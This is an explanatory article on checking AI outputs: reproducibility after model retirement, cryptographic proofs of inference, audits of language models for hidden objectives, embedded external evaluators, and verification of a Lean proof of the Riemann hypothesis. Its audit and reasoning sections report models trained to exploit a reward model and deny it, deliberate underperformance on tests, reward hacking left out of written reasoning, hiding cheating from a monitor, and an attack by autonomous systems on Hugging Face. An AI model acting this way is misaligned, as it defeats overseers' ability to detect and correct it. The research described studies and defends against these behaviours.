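Even when rounding is controlled, outside experts can't reproduce an answer if the model is no longer available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,931 uses of the 50 most common language models in 5,242 biomedical papers, found by searching abstracts for model names. In 42% of these cases, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years.

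For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement. The most common model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a retirement date of October 23, 2026. The 42% figure is probably too low, because the study counted models with no announced retirement date as safe, including GPT-4o, which accounted for 15% of all uses.

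A model can also change while its name stays the same. Wolfrath and colleagues mention that providers may update the weights, redirect requests or alter the model's behavior through further training without telling anyone. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this needn't be deceptive, since a provider may consider the model unchanged after routine maintenance. OpenAI says it won't make changes that affect the outputs of a *pinned* version, one whose name includes a date. But Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) write in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* that nobody has yet shown how well this promise holds in practice.

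Companies can withdraw hosted models soon after they are tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports tests run on hosted models between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of the 15 models it named had been withdrawn. One was Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published, so another team could still run it on its own computers, though perhaps not with the same settings. For closed models, only the company can restore the old version. The paper recommends saving every raw output with its date and treating a ranking of hosted models as a historical document. Readers can then recheck the scoring, even if nobody can generate the answers again.

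### How many studies anyone could repeat

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat studies from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. They looked at 85 papers that used language models, and 69 of those papers relied on OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those were complete enough to run.

The team ran each study several times and checked whether the published figure fell within the range expected to contain 95% of its own results. It didn't require identical outputs. Even so, it could not fully reproduce any of the five studies, though two seemed partly reproducible.

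Most of the failures had causes that can affect any computational research, such as missing code or data. The only obstacle specific to commercial language models was that some had been withdrawn. An outside team could not begin a proper test of 64 of the 69 papers, and the remaining five are too few to estimate how often published results are wrong.

### Checking which model answered

Even when a provider still lists a model, customers can't easily tell whether it produced the answers they receive. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller or more heavily quantized model without telling them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Outputs from 11 of them did not statistically match those from the weights Meta had published. The mismatches may have come from honest mistakes in the services' settings rather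 than fraud, but customers were still not getting quite the model they had asked for.

Black-box tests can often tell models apart. One method distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using only eight questions. Such tests are much less reliable when a model has been replaced by a nearly identical one, such as a slightly quantized copy.

An expert who has the weights can do better by feeding a sample of the provider's answers into the model and checking how it scores each token, given the tokens before it. This works even when a newly generated answer would diverge from the provider's, as the answers about Feynman did at the 103rd token. If "Queens" and "New" are nearly tied, either is acceptable. At temperature 0, a provider's token that scores much lower than the model's first choice is suspicious, and several such tokens are strong evidence of a different model.

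*DiFR* (2025) compares outputs within a tolerance like this and can detect 4-bit quantization from 300 tokens of output. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider also sends a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, which the expert compares with a re-run. Both methods allow for small rounding differences, so they could miss a change by the provider that has equally small effects. They also require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their main models.

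### Proofs that a particular model ran

Cryptographic proofs let a customer check that a particular model produced an answer, without having the model's weights. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different ones. It can then attach a proof to an answer, showing that the committed model produced that text from that prompt.

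This is useful because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. A classic example is Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. Suppose someone claims the product below, in which the 51 should be 50:

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    claimed A × B = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]                    [43 51]

pick random numbers:    r = (3, -1)
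B × r                   = (9, 13)
A × (9, 13)             = (35, 79)
claimed product × r     = (35, 78)
```

The last two lines should be equal but they aren't, so the claim is false. For 4,000-by-4,000 matrices, computing the product the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this test takes 48 million. The person making the claim must not know the random numbers in advance, or they could invent a wrong product that passes. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests and derive the random numbers from data the provider has already committed to.

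These proofs need exact arithmetic, so the provider has to replace the floating-point model with a version that uses whole numbers. This also stops the order of addition from affecting the result, but it changes the model slightly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that the whole-number version of one Qwen model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within two percentage points of the originals.

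Two teams published systems for large models in November 2026. Solberg's company, MoonMath.ai, built Sable, and Anthropic built FlashProve with several academic and industry collaborators. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve. The table's figures for Sable come from Solberg, and those for FlashProve come mostly from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

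| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights (about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | about 44 tokens a second |
| Work compared with answering | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times (three Qwen models) |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
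| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | yes | no |

The two teams measured the extra work against different software, so those figures are not directly comparable. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Progress has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 7 billion weights. The paper's own method generates proofs in milliseconds because it checks only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, so each check gives weaker evidence.

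Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the text stops. According to Solberg, who is describing a competitor, FlashProve checks only one token by default, with an option to check every token against a looser standard. FlashProve can hide the weights, which is a clear advantage for companies that keep their models closed, since Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

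Proving every answer would take 50 times the normal computing work, which would be too expensive for most services. A customer could instead receive the answers and then choose a random sample for the provider to prove. If the provider used the wrong model for 10% of the answers, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. Proving one answer in 100 would add about 50% to the provider's computing work.

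The customer also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's designers proved the soundness of their protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They also released two checkers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them.

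### The same mistake every time

A model that misreads a debt of £12,900 as £19,200 may make the same mistake every time it processes the form. Re-running the model or checking a cryptographic proof would confirm that it produced this answer, but wouldn't reveal that the figure is wrong. A reviewer needs the original form to find the error.

Repeating one answer can also hide how uncertain the model was. Suppose a model assessing an application gives "approve" a probability of 52% and "refuse" 48%. At temperature 0, it approves the application every time. If a reviewer instead samples from these probabilities 100 times, about 48 of the answers will be "refuse". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic inference partly because it hides this range of possible answers. That objection doesn't apply to repeatable software that lets the user change the seed. With 100 recorded seeds, a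 reviewer can see the range, and another expert can reproduce each answer.

Repeatability matters more for some claims than for others. In Patodiya's single-question tests, caching changed individual results but not the model's overall accuracy, so another team could confirm a published accuracy score without reproducing every answer. But a person challenging one refusal needs that particular answer and the exact input and settings that produced it.

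## How access changes an audit for a hidden objective in a language model

Re-running a language model can confirm that it gave a certain answer, but not what objective it learned in training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not.

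### A model that played to its grader

Companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. A chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. For example, if longer answers get higher scores, the chatbot learns to pad its answers.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and wrote documents that presented the flaws as real. They trained the model on these documents, then on conversations that exploited most of the flaws. The resulting model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, so the researchers describe its aim as pleasing reward models rather than as a set of odd habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

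The teams knew none of this and had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. A team that noticed chocolate in a soup recipe still had to connect it with the model's other quirks to explain it.

### Searching the data, probing the model and looking inside

The most direct technique was to search the training data, which the fourth team did not have. An auditor who has noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes can search for documents about recipes and ratings, and will soon find one that describes the supposed flaw.

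Probing a model's behaviour requires only the ability to send it text. Asking the model about its objective didn't work, because it had learned to deny having one. Making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply worked better. The training to hide the objective had covered what the model wrote as the assistant, so text it wrote as the user could still reveal the objective.

Looking inside the model requires its weights. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers and so spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large set of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum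 of a few features.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned features that people have labelled "cooking" (1, 0), "politeness" (0, 1) and "ratings" (0.6, 0.8). It can rewrite the activations (3, 4) in two ways:

```
3 × cooking + 4 × politeness = (3, 4)    total strength 7
5 × ratings                  = (3, 4)    total strength 5
```

Training penalises both inaccurate sums and high total strength, so the autoencoder learns the second version. If the "ratings" feature activates while the model writes a soup recipe, the auditor has a clue to the hidden objective. An auditor who also has the training data can search it for the documents that activate that feature most strongly.

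The labels are the weak point, because a person or another language model chooses each one by reading texts that activate the feature and can misread what they have in common. The sums are also approximate, so the part the autoencoder leaves out could contain what the auditor is looking for.

### What four teams can show

The result fits the idea that access matters, but it is weak evidence by itself. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, the chance that it would be the team with the least access was one in four. The experiment also can't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, because every successful team had both.

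The training data was unusually helpful here because the researchers had planted the aim by writing documents about it. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such document. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect by examining a model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

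The experiment also can't show how often auditors would accuse a harmless model, because every team examined one with a hidden aim. Anthropic later designed a test that included harmless models. An auditor, working with an automated assistant, had to find the three models in a group of five that had been trained to sabotage work inside the company. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would identify all of them one time in ten.

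In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and the auditors could not reliably tell them from models that were simply weak. Black-box tests failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones well. Training a suspect model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which led to false alarms. To use this technique, an auditor needs permission to change the model's weights or a company willing to do the training.

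### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have built auditors out of language models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one such auditor the model that the four human teams had examined. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models.

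AuditBench is the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, making 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents about it, and two from example conversations. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to admit to their behaviour, using a stricter method for half.

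The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's insides | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
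| Unusual prompting, done by the auditor itself | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Unusual prompting, with a helper model writing many prompts | no | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | no | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | yes | 22.3% |

"Unusual prompting" covers three techniques. The auditor can write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, make the model write as the user, or give it plain text to complete with no conversation around it. These techniques worked well only with a helper, partly because the auditor often ignored them. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it could have.

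The tools that use the model's internals helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, which had been trained on documents and had the milder secrecy training. On these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training, the average success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stricter secrecy training, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

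Sparse autoencoders were among the least useful of the five, although they occasionally made a large difference. One group of models was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. On the easiest version, the auditor identified this scepticism in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. But the auditor identified it in 15 of 16 attempts using text completion with a helper, without using the model's internals.

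In another case, the auditor missed a relevant clue from the autoencoder. The suspect model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results weaken the case that looking inside a model is always better, but they leave much of the advantage of the three successful human teams untested because the automated auditor never got the training data. The auditor was also a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger ones to use tools better. The term "black-box" is also used somewhat loosely, since two of the three unusual prompting techniques require control over the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, which ordinary customers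 of a hosted chatbot usually don't have.

The success rates also overstate the auditor's performance. A regulator who received ten guesses about a model, with at most one of them right, would still have to find out which, if any, was correct.

### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than the ability to send queries, partly because greater access makes audits more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know how each of 1,000 input numbers affects a model's score. With queries alone, that takes about 1,000 extra queries, each with one number slightly changed. With the weights, a computer can work backwards through the network and get all 1,000 effects at once, using about as much computation as a few queries. The auditor can use those effects to search for inputs that make the model fail. The method suits images better than text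 because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

They also argue that evidence from inside a model can help show that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can turn up examples, but finding none may only mean that the auditor asked the wrong questions. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that it can't tailor its answers in this way. No finite set of queries can guarantee that a model is free of planted behaviour without further assumptions about the model.

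In practice, though, it is hard to show that something is absent from a model's activations. If a program trained to detect the user's politics fails, the information may be absent or stored in a form the program can't read. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect, and the AuditBench results suggest that this is still a serious objection, at least for automated auditors.

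They also want auditors to have what they call *outside-the-box* access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can look elsewhere. The experiment by Marks and colleagues gives the strongest support to this type of access, since a search of the training data could lead straight to the planted documents.

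Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access, which they say carries fewer risks than deeper access and works the same way for any type of model.

### Access without handing over the weights

Companies object to deeper access mainly because their weights or methods could leak. Cybergenetics made the same objection about TrueAllele's source code, but a stolen language model could also harm the public, because criminals could misuse it with its safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can work with the weights without receiving a copy.

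A company can let an auditor study a model without handing over its weights by providing a research interface. The auditor sends a program to the company, which runs it on the real model and returns the results. The auditor could first develop the program on a mock model with the same structure. The company has to be careful about which results it returns, because some would reveal the weights. If the results show that an activation of 4 became 10 after multiplication by a weight, anyone can work out that the weight is 2.5. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

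Auditors can also work at the company's offices, on its machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

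A newer approach runs the test inside a protected computing environment meant to keep each side from seeing the other's secrets. The hardware keeps the data encrypted while it is in use and issues an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software is running. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the auditing organisation AVERI. The protection slowed the calculation by less than 5%, according to the chipmaker's measurements, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

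The pilot still required some trust in Google. Outsiders could not inspect all of the code, part of which was proprietary. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that some of Google's code would remain closed.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is part of the output, and the model can reach an answer for reasons it doesn't write down. A reviewer therefore can't assume the text shows how the model reached its answer, as a short rule list would.

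*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

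At a rate of 25%, silence tells a reviewer little. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint decided the answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If models never mention hints they didn't use, the chance falls only to 43%:

```
hint used, not mentioned:      0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375
hint not used, not mentioned:  0.5 × 1    = 0.5
chance it was used:            0.375 / 0.875 = 43%
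```

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a hint about a professor's opinion without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made its hints harder to use, and the models then almost always wrote out how they had used them. This is encouraging for audits, since a plan to evade a company's controls would probably take several steps.

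Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to read another's reasoning and look for cheating on programming tasks. This caught far more cheating than checking the second model's actions alone. But when they penalised that model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A reviewer therefore needs the training records to find out whether the company rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning.

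These figures are all for models from 2025 and may not hold for later ones. In November 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research was still preparing to examine whether OpenAI's models would reveal attempts at subversion in their reasoning. For an ordinary decision, a log of everything the model received is a safer record than its reasoning. The log would show that the professor's remark was in the prompt, and a reviewer could remove the remark and run the question again.

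### From final tests to embedded evaluators

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Their access to written reasoning had improved by early that year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided their most capable internal models with unedited reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up.

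Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most serious failures could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The problem arose earlier in development, so testing the final model could not have caught it.

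After that attack, Anthropic promised to bring evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic gave such access to a team from METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members got company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's reason, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some safety evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

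OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with its own subject. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | six people | six people for four months | six weeks from early December |
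| Access | employee-like, with internal tools | selected models, training data and monitoring records | a few models with unedited reasoning, selected safety tests |
| What the company may redact | any non-public information | confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May say that redactions affected its conclusions | yes | yes | yes |

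OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors missed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work, though he welcomes the help.

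OpenAI's terms also restrict publication in other ways. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell its readers so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish those results. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sends.

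Critics told NPR that the access OpenAI gives outside assessors falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce, another assessor, says its access is not comparable to an employee's and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

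### What readers of the reports can check

METR's first results from inside Anthropic appeared on November 5. They show that an evaluator with this much access can publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

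The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

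Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, which is more than defendants knew about FST's dropped loci. But readers can't weigh the evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently. One remedy would be to give a second organisation the same access and let it reach its own conclusions before seeing METR's. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

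*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct, such as a failure to monitor its models, unless the details would help someone exploit that failure.

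## Checking the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Readers of METR's redacted report could not see all the evidence behind it, but a formal proof includes every step in the file. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. Nobody could have read it in a day, but outside experts had certified that it was correct by the following afternoon.

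### From two factors to a formal proof

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number:

```
2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927
         = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287
```

Finding the factors reportedly took Cole three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. The factors are a certificate, so the check would work just as well if they had come from a faulty program or a lucky guess.

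A certificate can be this short because the claim is that something exists, so it is enough to produce it. A claim that no counterexample exists usually needs a longer one. Take the claim that n² + n is never odd, whatever whole number n is. Testing the first million values would turn up no exception but leave infinitely many untested. A proof covers them all:

```
1. n is either even or odd.
2. If n is even, n = 2k for some k, and n² + n = 2 × (2k² + k).
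3. If n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some k, and n² + n = 2 × (2k² + 3k + 1).
4. Either way, n² + n is twice a whole number, so it is even.
```

A proof checker goes through such a list and tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. A formal proof is much longer than this list because it also spells out details such as the algebra in line 3. Checking it takes no mathematical insight, so the checker can be a fairly small program. In Lean, the language of Alpöge's proof, this program is called the *kernel*. It checks the finished proof, so as long as the kernel itself is correct, a mistake by the AI that wrote the proof, or in the parts of Lean that help people write one, shouldn't get a false theorem accepted.

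### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians turned to formal proof for the Kepler conjecture after ordinary refereeing failed to settle it. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of the available space than the pyramid a greengrocer makes with oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the calculations. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the difficulty of verifying such a complex computer proof delayed its publication.

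In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and an international team finished it in 2014. The team used two proof programs, HOL Light and Isabelle, so a reader has to check that the statement proved in one matches the statement assumed in the other. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had named a complete proof in a single program as the ultimate aim. Even so, the formal proof settled the doubt that the referees could not remove.

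### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 he conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its predicted value.

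A single nontrivial zero off the critical line would have refuted the hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude had to prove that no such zero exists.

In his four-page announcement, Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. For his own amusement, he had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He thought it inappropriate to publish something so unreadable, so he released only the Lean code.

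Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena project's blog. It lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean has checked it, and he aimed them especially at code written by AI. The questions are whether the Lean statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four.

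### The statement, and a near miss

The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Translated into near-English, it reads:

```
for every complex number s:
    if   zeta(s) = 0
    and  s is not −2 × (n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, ...
    and  s is not 1
    then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4 and so on. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

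The condition that s is not 1 was missing when David Loeffler first announced the Lean statement of the hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But functions are easier to handle in Lean if they have a value everywhere, so Mathlib fills such gaps with arbitrary numbers, such as 0 for 1/0. Nobody had worked out what value Mathlib's zeta function took at 1. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have been a zero with the wrong real part, and that statement would have been false for a trivial reason.

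Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed this out. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) shows that the value is about −0.98, so the original statement was right by luck.

Mathlib also has proofs of well-known facts about its zeta function, such as that the function equals π²/6 at s = 2. These proofs help a reader trust the definition, because a mistake in it would probably have made some of those facts impossible to prove.

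### Compiling 175,187 files

Compiling a large Lean proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean in which Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

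*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the day of Alpöge's release that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them too.

Compiling is also a security risk, because Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation. Buzzard works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. Such code could also interfere with the checker, so the final checks used an export, a 62-gigabyte file that lists only the definitions and proof steps and contains nothing for the computer to run. Everyone who compiled the code got the same export.

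The export also reduces the computing needed to check the proof, since a reader can download it and skip the compilation. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on a machine running 64 calculations at once.

### Matching the proof to the statement

Code can compile and still not prove the theorem in its title. Here is the simplest way to cheat:

```
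axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

A two-line Lean file can assume the Riemann hypothesis in the first line and "prove" it from that assumption in the second. Lean accepts this because mathematicians sometimes need to add an assumption. A reader could easily miss such an assumption in 17 million lines.

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for the theorem above the list would include "shortcut". Sutherland found that Alpöge's result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one number.

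A subtler cheat would be to redefine a term, so that "zeta" meant some easier function. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement of the hypothesis and used only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and reported an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

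An expert who wants to know *whether* the theorem is true can leave almost all of the code to these checks. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, identifies two that contain the whole claim. The other 175,185 files only support it.

### Several independent checkers

By the evening of November 20, four checkers had accepted the proof on Sutherland's machines.

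| Checker | Written by | Language | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Lean's developers | C++ | about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Rust | 19:05 |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | Lean | 21:19 |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Lean | about 21:55 |

Lean4lean hit its default time limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it didn't support one kind of definition used there. The current version accepted everything.

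Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they all passed on November 21. Both mathematicians used Claude Code, a programming tool built on the AI that had helped find the proof. This would be a conflict of interest in an ordinary review, but it matters little here because the proof checkers produced the verdicts, and both men published their logs and what others need to repeat the work.

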